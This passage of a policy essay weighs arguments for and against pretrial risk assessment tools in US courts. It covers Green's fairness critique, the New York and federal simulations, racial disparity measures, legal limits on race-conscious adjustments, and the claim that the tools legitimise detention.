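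With this correction, Green can no longer claim a mathematical proof, because the theorem concerns imperfect tools and perfect prediction is one of its exceptions. His conclusion about the perfect tool rests on the much simpler fact that the tool's labels match the base rates. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the theorem, and someone who accepts the theorem can still reject the argument by denying the moral premise.

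One statistical test, *statistical parity*, does detect the disparity. It requires a tool to label the same share of each group high risk, so the perfect tool fails it whenever base rates differ. Berk and colleagues include it among their conditions for "total fairness", which even a perfect tool would then fail to meet. But few researchers want courts to adopt it. Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending, and Berk and colleagues mention the objection that it could lead a court to jail women who pose no danger to equalize the rates for women and men. In the invented court, filling the same 500 places with 250 people from each group would mean jailing 50 white defendants who would have had no new arrest and releasing 50 Black defendants who would have had one.

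Green applies his standard of substantive equality to the court, its use of jail, and the society that sends people there with unequal risks. He does not ask for statistical parity, and he says explicitly that he is not trying to turn substantive equality into a formula for a tool to satisfy. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, similarly argues that fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including the institution and the people it decides about, and that a model's statistics have little bearing on it. He also asks whether the use of COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. He does not answer, but he notes a long-standing debate, which need not involve race, about whether the state may jail people to prevent future crimes.

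His question raises a problem that Green's argument leaves out by focusing on the difference between groups. If the base rates in the invented court became equal, at 25%, the perfect tool would label 250 people in each group and the racial disparity would be gone, but the court would still jail 500 people for arrests that had not happened.

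## The case for using accurate tools

Defenders of risk assessment can accept all of Green's arithmetic. They reply that a court without a tool also has to predict. Lowenkamp, Skeem and Montoya (2024), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations*, point out that federal magistrates must weigh a defendant's danger to the public and chance of returning to court whether or not they look at a score. The Pretrial Justice Institute called in 2020 for courts to abolish the tools because the data behind them reflect structural racism. But judges deciding without a tool read the same criminal records. Defenders therefore want critics to compare a tool with the judge it would assist or replace, and they think the judge predicts less accurately and less openly.

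### Judges as predictors

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, cite research on how badly people reason about probabilities, and they expect even experienced judges to find it hard to predict how a defendant will behave. Judges also get lopsided feedback, because they may hear about it if a man they released commits a robbery but never find out that a man they jailed was harmless.

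The economist Ashesh Rambachan tested judges' predictions of risk using 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. He asked whether each judge's decisions could be explained by accurate beliefs about risk and a consistent way of weighing the harm of jail against the harm of release, whether strict or lenient. Courthouse News reported that the decisions of at least 32% of the judges could not be explained this way.

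Defenders also argue that a formula is easier to question than a person. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, observe that people often do not know why they made a choice and make up reasons afterwards. A judge therefore cannot reliably say whether she would have released a defendant if he had one fewer charge on his record. With the PSA, anyone can calculate how one fewer charge would change the score. If the 21-year-old shoplifter had no pending charge, his points for a new arrest would fall from 7 to 4, and his score from 5 to 3.

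This advantage depends on rules that many places lack. The 2019 article argues that the law should require developers to keep their training data and a record of the outcome and inputs they chose, and to hand these over for examination. Without such rules, the article warns, discrimination could become even harder to detect. COMPAS would not meet these conditions because its formula is secret.

### The New York simulation

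The best-known evidence that a model can predict better than judges also comes from New York City. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning model on more than 500,000 cases from 2008 to 2013. It predicted missed court dates, because New York law told judges to base their decisions on the risk of flight. The model used a defendant's age, current charge and prior record, but not race. The judges had the same facts and could also see the defendant and hear the lawyers. They also had a simple tool, a six-item checklist from a local non-profit.

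The judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. They released about half of the 1% whom the model ranked highest. This group missed court at 3.6 times the average rate and had new arrests at 2.4 times the average rate. Judges seemed to pay too much attention to the current charge and too little to the defendant's record. They tended to underestimate the risk of defendants like the shoplifter, who had a petty charge and recent trouble.

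It is hard to show that the model's choices would have worked out better, because nobody knows whether a defendant the judge jailed would have come back to court. New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, which partly solved this problem.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. Because the records show whether each of the lenient judge's 90 came to court, a researcher can use the model to choose 10 of them to detain hypothetically. If 7 of those 10 had missed court, 11 of the remaining 80 did too. That is four fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people detained.

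The method can simulate jailing more defendants but not releasing detained ones, because nobody observed what the detained people would have done if released. The study's main policy simulations require both, so Kleinberg and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records. These estimates would be too optimistic if judges jailed people for good reasons that the record does not show, such as a threat in the courtroom. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the gains remained large after they allowed for such problems.

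In one simulation, the court jails the same number of people but chooses them by the model's ranking. Missed court dates, which the study counts as crime, fall by up to 24.7%, and other kinds of crime fall by 11.1%, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the study's working paper. Violent crime also falls, although the model was trained to predict only missed court dates. In another simulation, crime stays the same and the number of people in jail falls by up to 41.9%.

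Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) estimate that the model would keep around 20,000 people a year out of jail in a city that jails about 50,000, and that most of those spared jail would be Black or Hispanic. But these two groups accounted for nearly 90% of jail stays, so almost any large cut would mostly benefit them, even one made at random.

In a further simulation, the researchers added a rule that Black and Hispanic people could not make up a larger share of those in jail than of all defendants. Missed court dates still fell by 23.0%, compared with 24.7% without the rule. This is probably the strongest result in the defenders' favour, because the rule gives up little of the gain from replacing the judges' rankings. But the rule does not correct any disparity in whom the police arrest, and it requires the court to take account of race, which the law makes difficult.

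The gains would probably be smaller today. In 2020 New York ended money bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, so many of the low-risk people the model would have released are now released anyway. The simulation also assumes that judges follow the model's recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, note that people often override an algorithm's recommendations, and courts that adopted real tools have had more mixed results than the simulation.

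### The federal simulation

Lina Montoya and others ran a similar exercise in 2024 for the federal courts, using the PTRA, the tool that federal officers already complete. Christopher Lowenkamp and colleagues report that detention would fall by 39% for Black defendants and 27.3% for white defendants if release decisions followed the PTRA instead of current practice. Lowenkamp helped design the PTRA, so an independent replication would be useful.

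If the disparity came only from differences in risk, switching to risk scores probably would not cut Black detention so much more sharply. The result suggests that current practice detains many Black defendants whose scores are fairly low. Lowenkamp and colleagues link the disparity in officers' decisions to heavy reliance on criminal history. But in the New York study, the model did better than judges partly by giving prior record more weight. Both findings could be right, since the two systems handle different charges and their officials may make different mistakes. Together they make it hard to claim that tools reduce disparity simply by giving criminal history less weight.

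### Ratios and gaps

In his argument about the perfect tool, Green compares how Black and white defendants would fare under it. The simulations suggest that defenders of accurate tools can answer him by comparing how each group would fare under the tool and under a judge.

In the invented court of the last section, 300 of 1,000 Black defendants and 200 of 1,000 white defendants would be arrested again if released. Suppose its judges, deciding without a tool, jail 400 Black defendants and 250 white ones. If they used the perfect tool, they would jail 100 fewer Black defendants and 50 fewer white ones. If the court also decided that only serious violence justifies jail, the perfect tool might identify only 40 Black defendants and 20 white ones to jail.

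| Detained, per 1,000 defendants in each group | Black | White | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges without a tool | 400 | 250 | 1.6 | 150 |
| Perfect tool, any new arrest | 300 | 200 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Perfect tool, serious violence only | 40 | 20 | 2 | 20 |

The last policy is the worst of the three by the ratio but easily the best by the gap. It is also the best on release rates, because Black defendants would be released at 98% of the white rate, up from 80% under the judges.

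The gap is the better measure of the harm that Green describes, because that harm depends on how many people are in jail. Reducing the number of Black detainees from 400 to 40 spares 360 people jail, and they benefit just as much even though the number of white detainees fell by a larger percentage. The gap also shows how many more Black defendants than white ones are still detained.

A high ratio is still a reason to look for a cause, such as biased records or unequal neighbourhoods, even when few people are in jail. It may also lead people who judge a group by who is in jail to think worse of that group. Under the last policy, two-thirds of the detainees are Black, compared with 62% under the judges. That is a harm, but it seems small compared with having 360 people at home instead of in jail.

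The ratio can also mislead in the opposite direction. Lowenkamp and colleagues note that it tends to be lower when the detention rate is higher. This is partly arithmetic. If a court detains two-thirds of its white defendants, the ratio cannot exceed 1.5, and if it detains everyone, the ratio is 1 and the gap is zero. Neither number means much unless the reader also knows how many people are in jail.

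The table supports the defenders' case less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, it assumes that judges now jail too many people. If they jailed 250 Black defendants and 200 white ones, the perfect tool would widen the gap from 50 to 100. The New York and federal simulations suggest that judges do jail too many, but this could vary by county. Second, accuracy accounts for the smaller part of the drop in the number of Black defendants jailed. Replacing the judges with the perfect tool frees 100 Black defendants. Limiting detention to serious violence, which a legislature could do without a better tool, frees another 260.

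The policy with the smallest gap would still need some way to find the few dangerous people, and real tools are weakest at this. In the last row of the table, 60 of the 2,000 defendants would commit serious violence. Suppose a good but imperfect tool caught half of them and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else. It would flag 30 people correctly and 194 wrongly. This policy therefore depends most on the tool being perfect.

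### Designing the difference away

Some researchers would go further and build the tool, or set its cutoffs, so that less of the racial difference survives. How far they can succeed depends on where the difference comes from, and Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) give a formula for separating the sources. They wrote it for hiring, but it applies to bail as well. Let Δ stand for the difference between two groups' averages. Then

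Δ(score) = Δ(truth) + [Δ(record) − Δ(truth)] + [Δ(best guess) − Δ(record)] + [Δ(score) − Δ(best guess)]

Here "truth" is what people would actually do, and "record" is the outcome that the developers chose to predict, such as a new arrest. "Best guess" is the best possible prediction of that outcome from the available inputs. The equation is always true because everything on the right cancels except Δ(score).

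Suppose that actual offending differs by 6 percentage points between two groups, recorded arrests by 10, the best prediction from the chosen inputs by 12, and the tool's scores by 13. Then 4 points come from using arrests as the outcome, 2 from the choice of inputs, 1 from the way the developers fitted the model, and 6 from a real difference in offending. Better design can remove the first 7 points. The tools' defenders and their critic agree that the other 6 would remain, which Kleinberg and colleagues call structural disadvantage and Green calls Population Inequity.

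One way to reduce the removable part of the disparity is to include race as an input to the tool. The 2019 article describes a hypothetical city where Black and white residents commit crimes at the same rate and police catch every offender, but half of all arrests of Black residents are false. A tool that predicts missed court dates without using race must treat every prior arrest alike, so it overstates the risk of Black defendants. A tool that uses race can give less weight to Black defendants' arrests, which makes its predictions equal for the two groups and makes the tool both fairer and more accurate.

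The article reports a similar effect in real data, although on college admissions. It used the school records of 4,274 white and 469 Black students to predict college grades, then simulated admitting the top half by predicted grades while holding the share with low grades at 14%. With a model that ignored race, 7% of the admitted students were Black. With a model that used race, 19% were. With a model that used school records adjusted to give both groups the same averages, 11% were. The sample of Black students is small, and the models predicted grades rather than arrests. But the comparison suggests that letting a model learn what a record means for each group works better than forcing the records to match.

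Richard Berk, who led the survey of fairness measures described earlier, tried adjusting criminal risk data. He and a co-author trained a tool on white offenders only and used it to score everyone, so a Black offender got the same score as a white offender with the same record. Because Black offenders may still have longer records, the two researchers allowed for further adjustments where the groups differed. Berk offered the method as a politically acceptable compromise and did not claim it solved the problem of fairness. The scores may no longer be calibrated after adjustments that bring the groups closer together, and Northpointe's defence of COMPAS relied on calibration.

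A court can also keep the scores unchanged and use a different cutoff for each group. Suppose an imperfect but calibrated tool sorts the hypothetical court's defendants into three risk bands.

| Chance of a new arrest | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 250 | 125 |
| 40% | 250 | 125 |
| 10% | 500 | 750 |

If the court jails everyone with a 40% or higher chance of a new arrest, it jails 500 Black defendants and 250 white ones. If it raises the cutoff to 60% for Black defendants only, it jails 250 from each group. The change frees 250 Black defendants, of whom 150 would have no new arrest and 100 would have one. The court should also consider the victims of any crimes behind those arrests. With different cutoffs, the court would also jail a white man with a 40% chance of a new arrest but release a Black man with the same chance.

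The court could instead raise the cutoff to 60% for everybody. It would then jail 250 Black defendants and 125 white ones. The ratio would stay at 2, but the gap would fall from 250 to 125 without any rule about race. The change would also lead to another 50 new arrests among the white defendants the court released.

Separate cutoffs can equalise the two groups' detention rates because an imperfect tool gives some people intermediate risk scores. A perfect tool would give nobody an intermediate score, so a court could equalise the rates only by releasing people it knew would be arrested again or jailing people it knew would not.

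### Does fairness cost anything?

Researchers such as Sam Corbett-Davies have argued that meeting the usual definitions of fairness means giving up some public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that part of this cost is illusory. Researchers measure accuracy against arrests, and arrest records exaggerate the racial difference in offending. A fairer tool that matches those records less well may therefore be no worse at predicting what courts care about.

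The researchers tested this on the COMPAS data from Broward County. Because the COMPAS formula is secret, they trained a standard statistical model on the data, then searched for a version that labelled similar shares of Black and other defendants high risk. They checked both models against two years of rearrest records. Their article uses "false positive" in two senses, so the table below follows their interpretation that the adjusted model almost never labels low-risk people high risk.

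| | Standard model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Black, labelled high risk, not rearrested | 63 | 2 |
| Black, labelled low risk, rearrested | 107 | 250 |
| Others, labelled high risk, not rearrested | 27 | 1 |
| Others, labelled low risk, rearrested | 124 | 171 |
| **Total errors** | **321** | **424** |

The adjusted model mistakenly labels 87 fewer people high-risk, but it gives a low-risk label to 190 more people who were later rearrested. Measured against the rearrest records, its errors rise by about a third. The claim that this loss of accuracy is overstated therefore depends on how badly those records misrepresent offending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. Without such data, neither they nor their opponents can show whether the true loss is small or large.

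They also found that ordinary models make the disparity worse. They divided the share of Black defendants with a favourable result by the share of other defendants with one, so a ratio of 1 would mean parity. The ratio was 0.48 in the original data and 0.37 in the model's predictions. They blame the bias in arrest records, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because any tool that turns probabilities into high and low labels can widen a difference between groups even when the data are accurate, as the calibrated two-label tool in the last section did.

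Their argument does not touch the perfect tool that Green has in mind, which works from accurate records of crime.

### The legal obstacle

Most of these adjustments are legally risky in the United States. American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating someone differently because of race, from *disparate impact*, applying a race-neutral rule that harms one group more. A separate cutoff for Black defendants is disparate treatment. A court would uphold it only if the government showed a compelling reason for it and could not achieve its aim with less reliance on race, and few racial rules pass that test.

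Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) expected courts to be "very uncomfortable" even with a tool that used race to correct its predictions, and thought this discomfort might be a mistake. When they wrote, the Supreme Court still let colleges consider race for the sake of diversity. It ended that in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which makes a race-conscious risk tool even harder to defend. A developer who uses race only to build the tool, and then applies one formula to everyone, has a better argument, but it is far from certain to succeed.

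The law tolerates disparate impact much more in criminal cases than in hiring. A job applicant can challenge a neutral rule that harms one group and make the employer justify it, but under *McCleskey v. Kemp* a criminal defendant has no equivalent challenge under the Constitution. McCleskey relied on a study by David Baldus and his colleagues of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases. After allowing for 39 non-racial factors, it found that defendants whose victims were white were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those whose victims were Black. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled, by five votes to four, that McCleskey had to prove a discriminatory purpose in his own case. The majority worried, in what Justice Brennan's dissent called "a fear of too much justice," that accepting his claim would open every kind of sentence to the same challenge.

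Together, these rules favour the kind of tool Green objects to. A tool that ignores race is fairly safe from constitutional challenge even if it sends Black defendants to jail at 1.5 times the white rate, but one that uses race to bring the rates together is vulnerable. A perfectly accurate tool that ignored race would be safer still, because nobody could point to an error as evidence of bias. The law still allows changes that apply to everyone, such as a higher cutoff or a rule that only serious violence justifies jail.

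### Green's answer

Green's objection to weighing fairness measures against each other also applies to these adjustments, even where the law allows them. They can only change who is released and who is detained. In the example with three bands, separate cutoffs produce equal numbers but still leave 500 people in jail. The 250 Black defendants whom the court frees return to the conditions that gave them a 40% chance of a new arrest, and the adjustment does not help them get to court or find work.

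Defenders of accurate tools can reply that judges must decide today whether to detain a defendant, and cannot fix schools or neighbourhoods themselves. If the New York estimates are even half right, better predictions alone could keep thousands of people a year out of jail in one city, most of them Black or Hispanic. A legislature could adopt a tool while also limiting the grounds for detention and spending money on the causes of risk. Green's case against accurate tools is therefore much stronger if adopting them makes those other changes less likely.

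## The case that the tools legitimise detention

Green thinks that adopting a risk tool makes deeper changes to pretrial detention less likely. He argues that the tool legitimises detention because a court that uses one looks more careful and neutral, so the number of defendants it jails appears justified and is harder to challenge. He wants reformers to refuse the tools even if they predict better than judges. Since 2018 many civil rights groups, and some organisations that used to promote the tools, have also turned against them, though not always for his reasons.

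### The standard Green applies

Green judges reforms by the standard of the prison abolition movement, which takes its name from the movement to abolish slavery. Abolitionists want to eliminate prisons gradually, by reducing the use of jail and prison while building other ways to prevent and respond to harm, including better-funded schools and health care. They would also end practices such as the death penalty and the use of criminal records to deny people housing or the vote. They object to reforms that make punishment more humane but put nothing in its place.

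By this standard, a tool must do more than spare some people jail this year. Suppose a county jails 400 people a year before trial, and a tool would cut that to 350. Over twenty years, the county would jail 7,000 people with the tool and 8,000 without it. But suppose also that, without the tool, public anger would have forced the county to halve detention after ten years. It would then have jailed only 6,000, so a tool that calmed the anger and prevented the cut would leave 1,000 more people jailed. On these figures, refusing the tool can be expected to reduce detention only if the later cut was more likely than not and the tool would have prevented it. The case for refusing the tools therefore rests on a political forecast, which people who want fewer defendants in jail can share without being abolitionists.

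Green takes his specific criticisms of risk tools from an older debate about law. In the twentieth century, legal scholars such as Duncan Kennedy and Mark Tushnet asked why court victories often changed so little. American schools, for example, stayed segregated and unequal well after the Supreme Court ruled against segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*. In what became known as the critique of rights, these scholars argued that a right guarantees a procedure while politics decides the result, and that talk of rights treats people one at a time and hides differences in power. They also thought a fair procedure can make an unjust result look acceptable. Green sees risk tools as the same kind of reform, because they are also meant to treat people neutrally, and he calls them indeterminate, individualistic and legitimising.

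### Why a tool does not guarantee fewer detentions

By "indeterminate", Green means that adopting a tool does not settle what will happen to the jail population, because people still make choices at every stage. Developers choose what counts as risk. They estimate the harm a person might do if released but leave out the harm that jail does to that person, including the later offending it can cause, so release always looks more dangerous. Staff choose how to answer the subjective questions that some tools include. In 2016 a New York prisoner was denied parole after a rehabilitation coordinator answered yes to a question about "notable disciplinary issues", although the prisoner had had no infractions in ten years.

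Officials also choose where "high risk" begins. In some tools, as few as 3.8% of the people in the highest category are later rearrested. Officials can change that threshold later, as New Jersey's did when they tightened their recommendations. Judges then choose whether to follow the tool. In Cook County, Illinois, judges departed from it 85% of the time and released far fewer people than it recommended. In one juvenile system that Green describes, judges often overrode recommendations to release but rarely overrode recommendations to detain.

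Green cites the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 as a historical warning. Congress worried that judges' discretion was producing racial disparities, so it tied sentences to mandatory guidelines. Much of the discretion passed to prosecutors, and both imprisonment and racial disparities grew.

Officials who can manipulate a tool to jail more people can also manipulate it to release more. Green replies that political incentives in American courts favour punishment, so officials will usually push the tool towards detention. He is probably right about the incentives, but they would also affect the reforms he prefers. A judge who ignores a recommendation to release someone can also find a way around a new statute. This criticism is a good reason not to expect a tool to empty the jails by itself, but a weaker reason to think that a county would do better without one.

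### Why a tool directs attention to individuals

A defendant's risk score is based on differences between defendants, so it leaves out whatever they have in common. Suppose that everyone in a county faces a two-hour bus ride to court, and a fifth of defendants miss a hearing. A tool built from the county's records can show that people who have missed court before are more likely to miss it again. It cannot show that a free shuttle would halve the number of missed hearings, because nobody in the records ever had one. The court gets a ranked list of people, which encourages responses aimed at individuals, such as jailing them or making them wear a GPS monitor.

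Green argues that better access to housing, health care and jobs would do more to reduce risk, and that the tools draw attention away from these. He similarly criticises supporters who look for bias only in judges' minds and so miss what he calls Population Inequity.

Much of this applies to any bail hearing, since a judge without a tool also considers one defendant at a time. The criticism applies more strongly to legislators and foundations, who could fund shuttles instead. They could also use the same data differently. *Fairness Deconstructed* (Movva, 2021) proposes that data scientists stop trying to measure how criminal each person is and instead study how the justice system treats whole communities.

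### Conceding *Salerno*

Critics argue that the tools legitimise detention by affecting both the accepted grounds for it and how judges defend their decisions.

When a court asks which defendants are dangerous enough to jail, it assumes that danger is a good reason to jail someone who has not been convicted. The Supreme Court accepted that reason only in 1987, in *Salerno*. John Logan Koepke and David Robinson, of the research group Upturn, argued in *Danger Ahead* (2018) that reformers who promote risk tools accept the *Salerno* ruling. In a passage that Green quotes, they write that doing so "ratifies recent erosions of the fundamental rights of the accused."

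The concession could make it harder for a defence lawyer to argue that danger should not count at all. If the groups that speak for defendants have asked the state to score danger at every first hearing, the lawyer may end up arguing only about the score. The concession could also affect legislation, because in a state that lets judges consider only flight risk, legislators who want courts to use the PSA's new-arrest score must first agree that danger counts.

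Baughman (2024) makes a broader version of the argument in *Taming Dangerousness*. Baughman writes that three waves of American bail reform have failed to improve detention rates, and that reformers and scholars have focused on danger and neglected the constitutional right to liberty before trial. As a result, detention has become the default.

But putting a number on danger can also reopen the question of whether detention is justified. Mayson, in *Dangerous Defendants*, observes that reform based on risk forces courts to decide what chance of a future crime justifies jail, if any does. The PSA gives a defence lawyer a figure to dispute, which a judge who simply calls the defendant dangerous does not. In Kentucky, about 26% of people in its highest category had a new arrest, so a lawyer can ask whether the state may jail four people to prevent the arrest of one. The Pretrial Justice Institute's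 *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) cites this figure to argue that the tools label people risky even though their chances of success are high.

### The score as a shield

The tools also protect the person who makes the decision. Officials whom the public distrusts have good reason to rely on numbers, because numbers let them make decisions "without seeming to decide", a phrase Green quotes from the historian Theodore Porter. Green also cites research in which probation officers and other staff said risk assessments gave them defensible grounds for their decisions and left them less open to criticism. Movva adds that a judge must give at least a nominal reason, whereas people accept an unexplained score if the tool is accurate enough.

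Suppose a judge jails the 21-year-old shoplifter from the first section. Without a score, she has to explain why, and his lawyer can reply that shoplifting isn't a sign that he is dangerous. If he scored 5 out of 6, she can point to the number instead, and the lawyer has a few minutes to challenge the tool or persuade her that his client is an exception.

A county can defend a racial disparity in the same way, by saying that everyone faces the same formula. In early 2020, Ohio's chief justice, Maureen O'Connor, responded to the charge that the tools were biased by saying that minority defendants may have more past convictions and "that is just a statistic that is real" (The Appeal, *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support For Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*). She added that judges must appreciate this and decide what the information is worth. Still, she was treating a record that the justice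 system helped to create as a plain fact. Green expects the tools to encourage this habit, and a perfect tool would encourage it further because it would have no errors to attack.

Tushnet called this "losing by winning", where reformers win a fairer procedure but lose the argument about the practice itself. One of Green's comparisons is with the right to a lawyer, which on this view makes the conviction of poor defendants look fair and so makes the system harder to criticise. But few people would take lawyers away from defendants to make the courts look worse, so Green needs a reason to treat risk tools differently. One possible reason is that a lawyer works for the defendant and can challenge the system in court, whereas a score helps a defendant only if it is low.

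### How reform organisations changed their minds

In 2017, Senators Kamala Harris, a Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Republican, introduced a bill to replace money bail with risk assessment. That May, five organisations of defence lawyers and public defenders endorsed validated tools. Their statement, NAPD's *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, acknowledged the worry about racial bias but said it "should not be used to deter" courts from using them. A later statement by defender groups, the *Joint Statement Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019), left out that reassurance and asked for continuing scrutiny by advocates and community groups outside the justice system.

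In July 2018 a much larger coalition of more than 100 civil rights, digital justice and community groups, led by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, published a shared statement of concerns about the tools. The groups warned that the tools could worsen racial disparities and allow further incarceration. They urged courts to do without them and called instead for fewer arrests, an end to money bail, severe limits on pretrial detention and proper hearings for defendants. Because many courts would use the tools anyway, the groups also set out ways to limit the harm.

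Individual signatories gave their reasons in The Leadership Conference Education Fund's *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*. Robinson, the co-author of *Danger Ahead*, said people should ask "risk of what?", because data on missed court dates cannot show who will flee or hurt someone. The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund, a charity that pays bail for people who cannot afford it, said New York City's tool had rated 88% of its clients as moderate or high risk and had not recommended them for release. Yet 95% of them made every court date. The fund also connected clients with services, so this is not a clean test of the tool, but it does show that a risk label can sound much worse than the outcome it predicts.

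The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), the philanthropy behind the PSA, replied on 31 July that the coalition had misunderstood the tools, which give judges information they may ignore and do not replace their discretion. It agreed that fundamental reform requires more than a tool. The reply addresses the fear that a computer will decide who goes to jail, but not the charge that scores shield judges, which assumes that judges still make the decision and use the score to defend it.

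The Pretrial Justice Institute reversed its position most sharply, after years of encouraging courts to adopt the tools in the hope that they would increase releases and reduce racial disparities. In February 2020, its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* stated, "We were wrong". The institute wrote that it had heard objections from civil rights groups, researchers and people affected by the system about three years earlier, but had been too busy fighting the status quo to listen. Some places that undertook reform had released many more people and others had not, but racial disparities had persisted in both. The institute now opposed using scores even to set conditions of release, and it still opposed money bail.

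In November 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute wrote that the tools put "a veneer of scientific objectivity" on weak guesses. It also complained that the colours seemed designed to alarm, since Denver's chart for matching risk to supervision used red for the strictest level.

The veneer remark comes close to Green's charge, but most of the organisations' objections concern the quality of the predictions. The institute's main complaint was that the data reflect racism. In July 2019, 27 academics wrote to officials in California and Missouri about "serious technical flaws" in the tools. A perfect tool would have none of these defects, so the organisations' change of mind supports Green less than it first appears to. These objections also left the organisations open to a reply based on the tools' record, which *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan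 and Austin, 2022) provided.

### Proposition 25

In November 2020 Californians voted on whether to keep SB 10, a 2018 law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessments. The bail-bond industry, which would have lost its business, had organised the referendum to repeal the law, and the referendum stopped the law from taking effect before the vote (Buskey, 2020).

Reformers disagreed about what to do. In Upturn's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, opponents of the tools asked the council to substantially rewrite the proposed rules, and noted that the 2018 coalition wanted courts not to use the tools at all. The state's Democratic Party supported the law when it reached the ballot as Proposition 25. Human Rights Watch, which also wanted to end money bail, opposed it because of the risk tools. About 56% of voters rejected the law, and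 California kept money bail.

The result is weak evidence of what Californians thought of risk tools, because bail companies and decarceral critics wanted the same vote for opposite reasons. Green calls the choice between adopting the tools and doing nothing a false one, and Meghan Guevara of the Pretrial Justice Institute told The Appeal that courts do not have to choose between money and risk scores. They are right as a matter of policy, but Californians in 2020 could vote only for a law that included the tools or for the system they already had, so rejecting the tools meant keeping that system.

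### Do tools make detention more acceptable?

Researchers could test the legitimation claim directly by describing the same detention to two groups, mentioning a risk score to only one, and comparing how many people in each group thought the decision fair. To find out whether the tools help the practice of detention persist, they could follow similar places with and without them and see which later passed laws to restrict it. The evidence so far is less direct.

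Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains immigrants, used a risk assessment to recommend whether to hold or release people it had arrested. Green reports that in 2017 the agency altered the assessment to recommend "detain" in every case. Immigration detention is a civil matter and does not depend on a criminal charge, but the example is still relevant because ICE kept the procedure for distinguishing between people after it no longer wanted to do so. This is strong evidence that officials can turn a tool to any purpose, but weaker evidence that the tool made detention more acceptable. The change became public, and immigrants detained in New York sued over the refusal of ICE's New York office to release people and won a preliminary order against it in 2020.

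*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) is the closest study of how judges in American criminal courts use scores. Sino Esthappan, a sociologist at Northwestern University, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023 and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of those courts. Most of the hearings began with the judge reciting, "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." When a score was inconvenient, judges said "despite" the score and then gave their own assessment of the case.

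A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old accused of possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal record. In another case, a public defender was citing his client's low score when she interrupted him and ordered the client detained, because the charge involved a gun with an extended magazine. Another judge, Brown, said he looked for the reasons behind a high score but went straight to the number when he was in a hurry.

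Esthappan concludes that judges legitimise punitive decisions by citing scores when it suits them and ignoring them otherwise. Judges fear news stories about a defendant they released who then hurt someone, but nobody holds them to account for jailing someone harmless. They therefore risk political damage by ignoring a high score but not by ignoring a low one.

In the study's most candid admission, however, a judge called Hall said that he sometimes used the score to justify a lenient decision that a victim opposed, such as not locking someone up. This cover may be more useful to judges who release people, since they run a greater risk of public attack. Esthappan relied mainly on what judges said about themselves and did not measure how their use of scores affected who was released. The interviews are good evidence that judges use scores as cover, but they do not show that this cover leads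 judges to detain more people or that it persuades the public.

Surveys show that people who work in the courts have mixed views of the tools. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 63% of judges said that they always or often agreed with the scores. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, by HRDAG, a group that analyses human rights data, reports that more than 80% of public defenders in a 2018 survey believed that the tools made racial disparities worse. Defenders are hardly typical of the public, but they argue against detention for a living, and they still objected after the tools were introduced.

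The tools also did not quiet public criticism. ProPublica's 2016 report on COMPAS led the Vera Institute, which built the first pretrial scale, to start warning about the tools, and two years later the coalition of more than 100 groups formed. An ordinary judge's habits rarely attract that much attention. Green could reply that much of the argument about COMPAS concerned its error rates and largely ignored whether to jail people over predictions. That fairly describes the academic dispute, but the coalition went on to demand severe limits on detention, so the tools gave some critics an occasion to raise that question.

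### Detention without scores

Defenders of the tools can also point out that preventive detention was growing before the tools were introduced. The federal detention rate has risen steadily for several decades, and Lowenkamp and colleagues report that federal courts now detain more than two-thirds of defendants. The federal tool, the PTRA, dates only from 2009. Pham notes in *For years, the Federal system has used a risk assessment algorithm* that release rates kept falling after officers began using it. The PTRA therefore cannot have started the rise in detention, although it may have made it easier to continue.

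Pham also reports that federal officers do not score undocumented immigrants. Officers generally skip the usual investigation for these defendants, assuming that all of them are high risk, and recommend detention almost every time. The assumption supports detention as a score might have, but gives a defence lawyer no figures to challenge.

A change in Maryland's bail law led judges to act more openly on danger. Since 2017, they have had to set money bail according to a defendant's ability to pay and the risk that he will miss court, without regard to danger, but they have kept broad power to refuse bail altogether. Jelveh and Becker found that bail amounts eventually fell by more than 70% and that more defendants were released, while judges increasingly held people with a high predicted risk of rearrest without bail. The reform concerned money bail, and Jelveh and Becker used predicted risk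 to study the judges' decisions. Reformers can therefore end up conceding that danger justifies detention even when their proposal does not involve risk tools.

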